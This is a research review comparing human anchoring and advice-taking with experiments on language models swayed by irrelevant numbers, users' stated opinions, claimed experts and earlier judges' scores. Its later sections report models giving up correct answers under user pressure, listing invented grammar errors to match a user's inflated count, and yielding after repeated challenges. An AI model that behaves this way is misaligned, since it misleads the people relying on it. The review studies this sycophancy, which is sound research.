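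How far a person moves toward a number also depends on its distance from their first estimate. A Bayesian listener who doubts whether the speaker is informed should move less once the number becomes implausible. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports six experiments in which the absolute shift kept growing with distance. The paper suggests that a simpler model fits better, in which the shift grows with distance, perhaps at a diminishing rate. The advice may never have been implausible enough for the shift to shrink, so the result counts against the Bayesian account only over the distances tested.

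### Anchoring as persuasion

Wegener, Petty and colleagues treat an anchor as a persuasive message. Research on attitude change distinguishes persuasion with little thought from persuasion with a lot. A person who is not thinking hard may take the anchor as a hint about the answer, in which case it matters whether the source seems credible. A person who is thinking hard may come up with reasons that favor the anchor, much as in selective accessibility, and an estimate based on those reasons should last longer and be harder to change. The first process involves an inference about the speaker, while the second can continue without one. If this account is right, an openly random number will have little influence as a hint but may still skew careful thought.

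Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, places anchors and advice on a single scale of source credibility. In three experiments, participants estimated the populations of a set of countries, saw figures for some of them, and then estimated all of them again. Figures from more credible sources had more influence. Participants who used the figures also revised their estimates for countries they had seen no figures for. Copying alone would not change those estimates, which suggests that participants had learned something general from the figures.

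The details fit a Bayesian listener less well. Credible figures had more influence mainly because more participants adopted them outright, whereas a Bayesian would normally have moved only part of the way. Participants were also more likely to reject a figure when they could see their own first estimate, although seeing it gave them no new information. The average shift toward a figure can therefore rise with credibility, as Bayes' rule predicts, even if few individuals follow the rule.

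Schweickart argues that people control how they use numbers, and he tested this against theories in which the influence is automatic. In a fourth experiment, participants answered questions, saw advice that they could use or reject, and later tried to recall their original answers. The recalled answers shifted toward the advice only among participants who had used it. This is evidence against an automatic effect on everyone who sees a number. But participants chose whether to use the advice, and those who rejected it may already have been surer of their answers and harder to influence. Schultze and colleagues instead measured the change in the estimates themselves, and found a larger shift than intentional use could explain.

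### When the person asking supplies the number

In the advice experiments, people receive a number from an advisor. When a user tells a language model "I think it is 160", the person asking for help supplies the number. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) studied this situation in people. Someone planning a project might ask a colleague how long it will take, or might add "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?", an example from the journal's summary of the study (OBHDP, 2024). People who asked for a quantity included their own number 20 to 50 percent of the time.

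Reif and colleagues ran five preregistered studies, with 6,981 participants, on why people offer their own estimate when asking for advice and what happens when they do. People offered a number more often when they wanted to make a good impression, and less often when they were trying not to influence the advisor. Offering a number improved the impression they made but made the advice less useful. *How To Avoid Anchors And Get Truly Independent Advice*, a blog post about the research, describes a study in which participants asked six advisors about the height of a building. Those who included their own guess got less accurate answers because the advisors' replies were too similar.

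The loss comes from errors the replies share. Averaging opinions works because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the person asking guesses 60 feet too high and every advisor moves 30 percent of the way toward that guess. All the replies then contain the same 18 feet of error, and adding more advisors does not reduce it.

Rational advisors could behave this way too. A colleague who hears "8 weeks" may reasonably assume that the person asking knows something about the project, and a Bayesian advisor would also move toward 8 weeks. The person asking makes a mistake if she then averages the reply with her own guess as though the two were independent, because she counts her own opinion twice. She may also become too confident. In the experiments on distance, advice close to people's first estimates made them more confident in their answers even when they left those answers unchanged. Reif,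 Larrick and Soll (2025) point out that the common recommendation to form an opinion before asking for advice could make the problem worse, because people may then pass that opinion on to their advisors.

The study shows that a questioner's guess can influence an advisor's answer, but it cannot separate trust from anchoring. Separating them would require advisors who know the guess is worthless, for example because the questioner drew it at random.

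### What remains without trust

The way an advisor is described clearly affects how much weight people give the advice. Bailey and colleagues combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that the average weight was 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. Perceived quality was the only characteristic of the people or tasks that independently predicted the overall weight. The paper reports a small difference between poor and neutral advisors in its regression but treats them as equal in its discussion.

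Even the weight of 0.32 could reflect an inference about the speaker, since a poor advisor, such as a novice, usually knows something. To isolate an influence that doesn't depend on trust, a study has to use advice with no validity at all.

Such experiments can make people seem to follow a number they ignored, because researchers commonly set negative weights of advice to zero. Suppose people ignore a useless number but revise their estimates anyway, and half happen to move 20 percent of the way toward it while the other half move equally far away. The true average weight is 0, but setting the negative weights to zero raises it to 0.1. Bailey and colleagues think the problem is usually minor because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. It would be most serious for advice that people had no reason to follow.

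Hütter and Fiedler's comparison of advice with arbitrary anchors avoids much of this difficulty, because any inflation should affect both conditions. People gave the advice more weight, plausibly because they trusted its source, but they also moved toward the arbitrary anchor, which trust does not explain. Together with the useless-advice experiments, this suggests that trust explains part of a number's influence on people and that some influence remains without it. The size and cause of this remaining influence are uncertain, though selective accessibility explains more easily than early stopping why people who already have an estimate would still move toward a useless number.

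## Language models given a number from a slot machine, a reference source or a user

Language models, like people, shift their answers toward numbers that seem irrelevant to the question. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested this with 50 factual questions from a dataset of anchoring experiments on people. One of their prompts begins "The slot machine stopped on 64", followed by the question of how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Another uses 79 instead, and a control prompt contains only the question.

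### A slot machine's number

Owusu and Feldman ran these prompts on six small models, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. Each set of three included a base model, an instruction-tuned model trained further as an assistant, and a distilled model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to nine candidate answers, which for Gandhi run from 64 to 79, rather than using the models' written answers. They added up the absolute changes the anchor caused in the nine probabilities and halved the sum. A result of 0.1 means a tenth of the model's probability moved from some candidates to others. In 82.5 percent of trials, the model's average answer moved toward the anchor.

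The shift was smaller when the model was more certain. Owusu and Feldman define certainty as the highest probability that a model gives to any candidate when it sees only the question. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the shift was smaller by 0.037, or by 0.052 in an analysis that allows for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy, measured by how close the model's average answer was to the truth, made no significant difference once certainty was in the analysis (p = 0.48 and 0.74). A model that was sure Gandhi died at 70 would shift towards the slot machine's number about as little as one that was sure of the right age, 78.

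A Bayesian listener would show the same pattern, since she can't allow for errors she doesn't know she is making, but so would a model that copied blindly. Suppose that mentioning 64 triples the odds of the answer 64, whatever the source. A model that gave 64 and 78 equal probability would go from 50 to 75 percent on 64, a shift of 0.25. A model with 5 percent on 64 and 95 percent on 78 would go to about 14 percent on 64, a shift of 0.09. Bayes' rule also triples the odds when the evidence is three times as likely if the answer is 64 than if it is 78, so the two explanations predict identical shifts. Insufficient adjustment fits as well, and Owusu and Feldman mention one explanation of this kind, the resource-rational model of Lieder and colleagues, as a possible reading.

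High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones did, and the difference was significant in four of the six models. This may be partly because the instruction-tuned models did not always move toward low anchors. The measure counts any change in the probabilities, including changes away from the anchor. Both base models moved toward low anchors in 92 percent of trials, but the instruction-tuned Llama did so in 64 percent and the instruction-tuned Qwen in 50 percent, no better than chance. These two instruction-tuned models moved toward high anchors in 78 and 86 percent of trials, respectively.

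Seeking approval probably doesn't explain the shifts in the base models, since nobody had trained those models to please a user. Certainty clearly predicted resistance in the instruction-tuned and distilled models, but it had almost no effect when Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models. Each base model did show the relationship on its own, though for Qwen it was only marginally significant. The two models' certainty scores are apparently on different scales, which hides the relationship when the data are combined.

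### The same number from two sources

Testing whether a model weighs the source of a number requires changing the source while keeping the number the same. Jhang did this for 50 questions with numerical answers, comparing a random-number generator with a "reliable reference source". The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5, so a question with a true answer of 110 days would have anchors of 165 and about 73 days.

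For each source Jhang calculated an anchoring index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, and then a selectivity score,

selectivity = index for the reference source − index for the random number.

An ideal Bayesian listener would have an index of 0 for the random number and a positive index for the reference source, and so a positive selectivity. A model that copied both numbers would have two equal indices and a selectivity of 0. A model that already knew the answers would also have a selectivity of 0, because it could rightly ignore both numbers, which are wrong. The selectivity score is therefore informative only alongside the two indices.

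The index for the random number varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without extended reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, roughly twice the usual index for people. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates after the high anchor were about 2.15 times its estimates after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, the index was 0.04, so its estimates were about 3 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Two more recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also had small indices.

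The models did not respond uniformly to the change of source. Qwen3-8B already adopted the random number almost fully, so changing the source could hardly increase the number's influence. In Jhang's preregistered tests, the random number had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b. GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many questions correctly in a preliminary round, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed that screening, so prior knowledge of the answers is less likely to explain why the random number had no significant effect on them.

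The experiment has two limitations. The random number came with a question about whether the answer was higher or lower than that number, which could make it look relevant and so reduce selectivity. The index also depended on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for random numbers fell to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

### A user's number

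When a user says "I think it is 160", the number is both a possible anchor and a claim. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, combined the two using 123 passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. The prompt stated an exact number of errors in the text and asked the model to list them all. In one version the stated number was two too high, and in another it was two too low.

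The two versions differ by four errors, so dividing the change in the reported count by four gives an anchoring index. The index was 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.82 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated count exactly in 93 to 100 percent of their answers. Without any stated count, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average, so the inflated count lowered its total.

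A Bayesian listener who trusted the user completely would also accept the count, but her trust would give her no reason to invent errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o listed that error again along with five false ones, four of them about spaces that weren't in the text. Giving the true count barely helped the models find the actual errors. In a second experiment with 83 passages, giving it raised a score for agreement with the true count by 0.22 on average, but a score for correct edits by only 0.04, both on scales from 0 to 1.

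Yang does not attribute the result to anchoring alone, because the models may have been imitating the number or following an instruction. A model could reasonably read "Find and list all of them" after "exactly six errors" as a request for six items. Both Gemini models reported too few errors regardless of the prompt, so their low scores may reflect a general tendency to list few errors rather than any special resistance to the user's claim.

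*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) presented the number more clearly as an opinion. The study used 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers and added a remark that began "In my opinion the right answer is" and gave a wrong answer. It tested eight models, each with and without extended reasoning. Average accuracy without the remark was 59 percent.

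A bare wrong number, chosen to match a typical human error, reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percent of its original level. The same number with a fallacious justification written by the researchers reduced it by 7 percent. A wrong answer that one of the models had given earlier, presented with that model's reasoning, reduced it by 34 percent. Every model lost accuracy, and extended reasoning did not clearly protect against the loss.

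The difference between 7 and 34 percent is hard to explain by copying alone, since the prompt contains a wrong answer in both cases. If the models treat an argument as evidence, a convincing one should have more influence. But the wrong answer also differed between the two cases. Other models probably find an error plausible if a good model has already made it, so they might have followed it without the reasoning. Avena and colleagues also didn't test the same wrong number as a slot machine's result, so their experiment can't show how much of the 11 percent comes from the user's opinion and how much from the number's presence.

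### A score from an earlier judge

Companies increasingly use language models as judges to score other models' output. Scores from earlier rounds often remain in the prompt, where they can act as anchors. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, below the 4 needed for acceptance, and did not tell the models that it was random.

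Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fell by 22 percentage points.

Some movement was reasonable, because the models could not know that the score was random. But if they were weighing or copying the number, an earlier score of 1.0 should generally have pulled them down further than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this for GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing. The average score was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have inferred only that a previous judge had found the text unacceptable.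 A Bayesian listener who found very low scores less credible could also respond this way, since giving the lower score less weight would offset its greater distance from the listener's own estimate. On a summarization task, however, the same model's score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score.

The researchers also replaced the earlier score with an earlier label, which turns the anchoring test into something like a test of factual sycophancy. They used messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance and sorts them into three categories. For 219 messages, they gave GPT-4.1 a random wrong label as the earlier result. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without the label, and it changed 17 of those 167 (10.2 percent) to the wrong label. For another 222 messages, the earlier label was a real mistake by an older classifier. Showing GPT-4.1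 this label reduced the share it corrected from 21.6 to 11.3 percent.

A record of an earlier judgment can lower the scores a model gives and flip the categorical labels it assigns. The prompt presents the record as an earlier evaluation, not as the user's opinion, so deference to the user doesn't obviously explain the flips. But the scores and labels came from different tasks, and the similar effects may have different causes.

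### A price from an intern or from McKinsey

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, varied both the number and its source. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a price for a premium T-shirt, given its costs, target profit margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, the models recommended $63.71 and $56.97 on average, respectively. The researchers then added a sentence that attributed a suggested price to an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, another language model or an unspecified "previous analysis". They ran each combination of source and price 300 times.

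Claude gave more weight to more credible sources when the price was plausible. It lowered its average price by $2.66 when an intern suggested $52 and by $7.92 when McKinsey did. These shifts correspond to weights of 0.23 and 0.68. By the Bayesian formula, Claude treated the intern's typical error as about 1.8 times its own and McKinsey's as about 0.7 times. The unspecified analysis had nearly as much influence as McKinsey.

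The average changes from the models' own prices across all seven sources were as follows. The researchers chose the moderate prices separately for each model.

| Price suggested to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Change in its price | Price suggested to GPT-5.4 Mini | Change in its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | $10 | −$5.26 |
| $30 | −$4.35 | $26 | −$8.30 |
| $52 | −$5.38 | $47 | −$4.51 |
| $65 | +$0.49 | $58 | +$3.55 |
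| $78 | +$6.41 | $70 | +$11.42 |
| $100 | +$5.40 | $90 | +$17.76 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | $160 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | $1,000 | +$5.55 |

Both models' shifts grow with distance and then shrink, as the Bayesian account predicts for a listener who doubts whether the speaker is informed. A model that added a fixed fraction of the distance would have raised its price far more for $1,000 than for $78. This pattern is better evidence for the Bayesian account than the human experiments on advice, where the shift usually kept growing.

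GPT-5.4 Mini fits the account less well. The source hardly mattered for a suggestion of $70, which raised the average price by $11.41 when it came from the intern and $11.07 when it came from McKinsey. At $90 McKinsey had much more influence than the intern, but at $160 it had slightly less. When an intern suggested $58, the model's own median price, the average rose by $6.07 to about $63. Neither trust in the intern nor copying explains why the average rose past the suggested number. The mere presence of a suggestion seems to have raised this model's prices.

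That general increase also explains most of why the high price seemed to have a larger effect than the low one. GPT-5.4 Mini's average rose by $11.42 after the moderately high price but fell by only $4.51 after the moderately low one. Measured from its average after the $58 suggestion, the rise is $7.87 and the fall is $8.06. The same calculation for Claude gives a rise of $5.92 and a fall of $5.87. At moderate distances, then, these two models do not show the stronger effect of high anchors that Owusu and Feldman found.

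Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested whether the models relied more on suggestions when they had less information. They replaced exact figures in the product description with ranges, or left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. A Bayesian who is less certain should move further toward a suggestion. Some shifts grew and others shrank. This is a weak test of the theory because the models may not have become much less certain. Their own recommendations were about as consistent when they were given the poorer descriptions as when they were given the full one.

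The timing of the suggestion had the largest effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers waited for the model's recommendation, then asked whether it was sure and gave the suggested price and its source. Claude adopted the $78 suggestion exactly in 14.8 percent of cases when it came at the start and in 97.5 percent when it came as a challenge. Even when the suggestion came from an intern, Claude adopted it after the challenge about 95 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini adopted the equivalent price in 32 percent of cases after one challenge, and how often it did so still depended on the source.

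A Bayesian listener should reach the same estimate whether she hears evidence before or after stating her view. She could treat a challenge as further evidence, because the user has seen her answer and still has doubts, but repeating the same intern's suggestion should add little. Claude adopted $160 in 12.6 percent of conversations after the first challenge and in 83.4 percent after up to five, although the later messages were only more insistent. This pattern fits giving in to pressure better than updating on evidence. Even so, Claude never adopted $1,000, and it adopted $10, which was below the cost of making the shirt, in only 13 percent of conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted $10, $160 or $1,000.

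Unlike a random number, a seller's opening offer in a negotiation gives information about what the seller will accept. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models playing sellers to use anchoring, and found that it affected the negotiations much as it affects those between people. A buyer who moves toward the seller's first price may be responding to the information in it, so negotiations are poor evidence of anchoring on useless numbers.

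Gemini models gave unusual results in several of these experiments. Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped Gemini 3 Flash from their main analysis because its answers were unreliable and hardly responded to either the price or the source. Yang's two Gemini models barely responded to the stated count, and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest absolute loss of accuracy in the experiment by Avena and colleagues. Models that resist a stated number may also tend to resist a user's opinion, but unreliable pricing answers and a habit of listing too few errors could make a model look resistant when it isn't.

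### Why would a user mention a slot machine?

A defender of the Bayesian account can object that the user still chose to mention the slot machine's number just before asking Gandhi's age, presumably for a reason. A model that used 64 as a hint would then be deferring to the user rather than to the machine.

Owusu and Feldman's prompts don't rule out this reading, because Owusu and Feldman never tell the model that the number is irrelevant, and both 64 and 79 are plausible ages at death. *Anchors in the Machine* invites this reading even more strongly by telling the model where a roulette wheel landed and then asking whether the answer is larger or smaller than that number. The experiments with error counts, earlier scores and suggested prices don't rule it out either, since they all present the number as genuine information.

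Jhang's random-number condition excludes trust in the number as an explanation for one model, Qwen3-8B. The prompt describes the generator as unrelated to the question. A listener might still suspect a hint, especially because the comparison question uses the number, but a Bayesian would move her answer only as far as that suspicion justified. To match Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95, she would have to give at least one of the two numbers about a 95 percent chance of being informative, just after reading that it was random. Copying is a much simpler explanation. The model may have failed to process the description of the generator, but in that case it was not weighing the source at all. For gpt-oss-120b, a 4 percent suspicion would be enough to produce the index of 0.04, so a little trust in the number remains possible.

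A model told to ignore a number can no longer assume that the user mentioned it because it was relevant. In one test, Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that the earlier score and the other information about revisions must not influence its judgment. On the summarization task, the model stopped responding to the size of the earlier score, but its average score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. The remaining drop may have been a reaction to the mention of a revision, since it was no longer a pull toward a particular number. On the marketing messages, the instruction lowered the flip rate from 10.2 to 4.3 percent and eliminated the average loss of accuracy. GPT-4.1 could therefore disregard most of a wrong label's influence when told to, which fits better with weighing the label's relevance than with copying it automatically.

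Jhang tested the same distinction with choices instead of numbers. Six model configurations judged which of two options was better for a person in 32 everyday decisions. In some prompts, Jhang called one option the status quo or the preselected default and stated that this label had been assigned at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option. The adviser's recommendation shifted the judged probability by more than 5 percentage points in every configuration. Several random labels had small average effects, but none was confirmed in the registered tests. The six configurations included Qwen3-8B, which had followed random numbers almost completely, although Jhang did not run registered tests on it. A model's response to a random number may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats a random label on a choice.

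## Language models given the same false claim from a user, an expert or a tool

If a model treats a user's opinion as evidence, an expert who endorses the same answer should sway it more than the user does. If it agrees to win approval, the user's opinion should have an influence that no other source has. Shapira and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, most with ten answer options.

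### The same wrong answer from different sources

The researchers used their suggested-answer test and changed only the source of the wrong answer. In the user's version, the cue was something like "I believe the answer is C". Other versions attributed the same answer to a friend or another person, to a professor or other expert, to a textbook or other reference work, or to several independent sources that agreed. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

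Models adopted wrong answers from every kind of source. They did so far more often with credible outside sources than with users, and more often with users than with a friend or other person. A model can therefore abandon a correct answer even when the user hasn't endorsed the wrong one.

Most models followed a user's report of what the tool returned nearly as often as they followed the tool itself. The user is also the speaker in "I believe the answer is C", so the difference between that version and the report comes from the support for the claim. The order of sources by how often models followed them was the same when the claim came later, in a challenge that began "Are you sure?"

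Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words. They used two prompts that endorsed the same wrong answer, one beginning "According to the verified source" and the other "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The table gives the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Verified source | User who claims expertise |
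|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in the other three models. The user's effect was 85 percent as large as the source's for Qwen3.5-27B and 75 percent as large for OLMo-3.1-32B, and the two effects were about equal for OLMo-2-32B.

The word "verified" implies that someone has checked the answer, so the two prompts differ in how well supported the answer is as well as in who gives it. Wording clearly matters, because in all five open-weight models, which anyone can download, a hedged suggestion from a source changed the fewest answers and a verified one changed the most. But reliability alone does not easily explain the results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, since an expert's opinion should count for something. These models may not believe users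 who call themselves experts. Alternatively, their developers may have trained them to discount what users say, which Kumar and Chopra describe as an increasingly common aim. In that case the speaker's identity would matter apart from reliability, but the models would defer less to users, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

### Stated accuracy and agreement among sources

Describing a source as an expert or a friend does not specify how reliable it is. In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues told models that an independent source was correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and the source then endorsed the wrong option. Models adopted its answer more often as its stated accuracy rose, which would not happen if they were only copying the answer.

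With ten options, a source that is right 20 percent of the time does better than chance. How much evidence it provides depends on which wrong options it tends to choose. If a source with accuracy p spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the endorsed option against the right one by 9p / (1 − p). The endorsed option was the wrong answer that another model found most plausible, so a real source might well choose it more often than other wrong answers. If half of the source's mistakes fall on that option, the factor is only 2p / (1 − p).

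| Stated accuracy | Factor if mistakes spread evenly | Factor if half fall on the endorsed option |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 81 | 18 |

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent and the endorsed option 5 percent, or odds of 18 to 1. If the source is right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the model should switch to the endorsed option. If half of the source's mistakes fall on that option, the model should consider the two answers equally likely. Following such a source to a wrong answer can therefore be reasonable. Adoption rates rise with the source's stated accuracy, which is the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but the rates alone do not show whether the models moved by the right amount.

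A Bayesian listener should also give more weight to several sources than to one, if they formed their opinions independently. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that all five models tested deferred markedly more often to several authorities who agreed on a wrong claim than to a single authority. The number of ordinary participants seems to matter less. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten other participants often had no more influence than five, and in many cases less. Ten people who may have copied each other are not much better evidence than five, but they shouldn't be worse. In the same experiments, models conformed readily to an answer close to their own and hardly at all to a distant one, which is how a listener who doubted that the others knew anything would behave.

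### When the user disagrees with the professor

A model that follows a source described as highly accurate may still be agreeing with the user, who presumably trusts that source. Shapira and colleagues separated the two by having the user and the source endorse different wrong answers. In one prompt, a university professor gives one answer, and then the user says "I believe the answer is" followed by the other. The researchers also swapped the answers and varied who spoke first, so that neither an answer's appeal nor its position could decide the result.

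When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source over the user, often by a large margin. A simple tendency to agree with the user does not easily explain this. A model seeking the user's approval could still follow the professor, if a correct answer would please the user more in the end and the professor is the better guide to it. But such a model would behave much like one that weighs evidence, and no experiment on sources could easily distinguish them.

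The result covers only cases in which a model abandoned its original answer. It shows which speaker has more influence, but the user could still have more than their reliability would justify.

### When claimed expertise matters

If models weigh reliability, a user who claims expertise should influence them more than one who admits to being a beginner. The evidence on this conflicts. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, by placing a user's wrong opinion before each multiple-choice question. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average, though this includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed each model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percent.

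Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite on medical exam questions. After the answer options, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident or board-certified physician "thinks the answer is" a wrong letter. The physician's hint lowered accuracy from roughly 60 percent to 15 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent in Qwen3-8B and 34 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The effect weakened with each step down in rank, and a first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

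Differences between the models cannot fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Joswin and colleagues point to three differences between the prompts. Their speakers held recognized credentials, while Wang and colleagues described levels of competence. Joswin and colleagues also matched the speakers' expertise to the questions, while Wang and colleagues paired fields and questions at random, so someone from machine learning might give an opinion on high school biology. Finally, the hints in Joswin and colleagues' study described a third person's rank, while the users in Wang and colleagues' study described their own expertise.

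The last explanation is not enough on its own. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) had users challenge a model's answers to economics questions in a neutral tone, assertively, or as an expert in the field. Models generally yielded more often to the expert, even though the expert was the user. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, expertise raised only the baseline rate of yielding. In GPT-5.4, it made yielding rise more sharply as the model became less certain, and in Olmo 3.1 32B it did both. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to what a Bayesian listener would do, since a listener who is sure of an answer should rarely change it, even when an expert disagrees.

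| Study | Models | How the prompt presented expertise | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven of about 7 billion parameters | User's own description, in a field paired at random with the question | Almost none |
| Joswin and colleagues | Three of 8 to 9 billion | Another person's medical rank, on medical questions | Large |
| *It's Not Always Sycophancy* | GPT-5.4 and three of 24 to 32 billion | User as an expert in the field, when challenging an answer | More yielding, in different ways |

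The conflict most plausibly comes from how well the expertise matched the question. A machine learning researcher knows little more about high school biology than a beginner does, so a listener who weighed reliability would treat them almost alike. The near-zero effect in the seven small models is therefore weak evidence that they ignore reliability. The position of the claim also differed. *Token-Level Diagnosis* found that models deferred more when an authority's claim came after the question than when it came first. That could have strengthened the physician's hint, but it doesn't explain why the first-year student's hint had so little effect in the same position.

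### First person, motives and things taken for granted

Wang and colleagues found that all seven models agreed more with an opinion introduced by "I believe" than with one introduced by "They believe". This fits with the finding that users influenced the four frontier models more than friends did. By the standard that Atwell and colleagues use, this extra influence counts as sycophancy.

Some of the difference could still come from how strongly each prompt appears to support the answer. Someone who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C" reports an opinion without endorsing it, perhaps because she doubts it, while "I believe" commits the speaker to the answer. But nothing in the two prompts suggests that the user knows the subject better than the friend, so an effect of the user's identity remains a natural explanation.

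A speaker's motives also affect reliability. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet take motives into account in a two-player game. Both players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second player had harder images with the same answers, guessed, and then saw a number from the first player. The prompt described this number either as advice or as the first player's real answer, which the second player had "spied". Models moved further toward the number when it was spied than when it was advice, and further when the players shared the rewards than when they competed for them.

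This is what a listener should do, because a rival can give misleading advice but has no reason to falsify a private answer. The experiment also connects claims to anchoring, because the source of a number affected how far the models moved toward it. It is less reassuring that the models, when they reasoned step by step, moved more than 60 percent of the way in three of four cases. People in the original experiment moved 34 percent of the way toward advice and 37 percent toward a spied answer.

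Changing the model's role can disrupt this sensitivity. In the study's experiment on product recommendations, the speaker addressed either the model itself or a user whom the model was advising. The judgments of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correlated with those of a rational listener at 0.79 when the speaker addressed the model, but at −0.14 when the speaker addressed the user. For OpenAI's reasoning models, the correlation fell by about 0.1. The recommendations and incentives were the same in both roles, so the evidence about the speaker doesn't explain the drop.

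Listeners accept other claims because the speaker treats them as already agreed. Someone who says "My sister arrives on Friday" takes for granted that she has a sister, and listeners normally accept this without comment. Linguists call this accommodation. Epistemic vigilance is the opposing habit of checking whether a speaker or claim deserves belief. Cheng and colleagues use both ideas to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

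All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested had higher Pander Scores when the user assigned a task that assumed a claim, such as writing a leaflet on how social media makes teenagers anxious. The researchers kept only prompts for which two other models were at least 90 percent certain that the truth of the claim mattered, so harmless requests for fiction should not explain the result. Accommodation would explain it, but reliability does not, because assigning a task doesn't make the user more reliable. The models may have accepted the claim as background, or may have prioritized completing the task.

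### The best case for approval-seeking

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) draws on ingratiation theory, which the psychologist Jones proposed in 1966 to describe how people win others' approval. One strategy he identified is conforming to the other person's opinions. On this view, sycophancy is the gap between the position someone holds independently and the one they express to a person whose approval they seek.

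On factual questions, the strongest support for this view comes from tests in which the user says they want a particular answer to be true. Such a wish is hardly evidence, so a model that responded only to evidence would respond much less to it than to the user's opinion. But when Shapira and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B changed 57.7 percent of its correct answers in response to a wish and 57.4 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 73.6 and 51.3 percent.

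The two models may have taken the user's wish for a particular answer as an instruction to obey, rather than agreeing to win approval. They did not treat the wish quite like evidence, either. When a system prompt told Llama to avoid being overly agreeable, the share of answers it changed to satisfy a wish fell from 57.7 to 4.3 percent, but the share it changed when the user argued for a wrong answer fell only from 89.7 to 79.2 percent. In Qwen, the same instruction lowered the share for wishes from 73.6 to 41.8 percent and the share for arguments from 72.1 to 70.1 percent. Some agreement with users thus seems to depend on a tendency to please that an instruction can reduce, while agreement with arguments is harder to remove.

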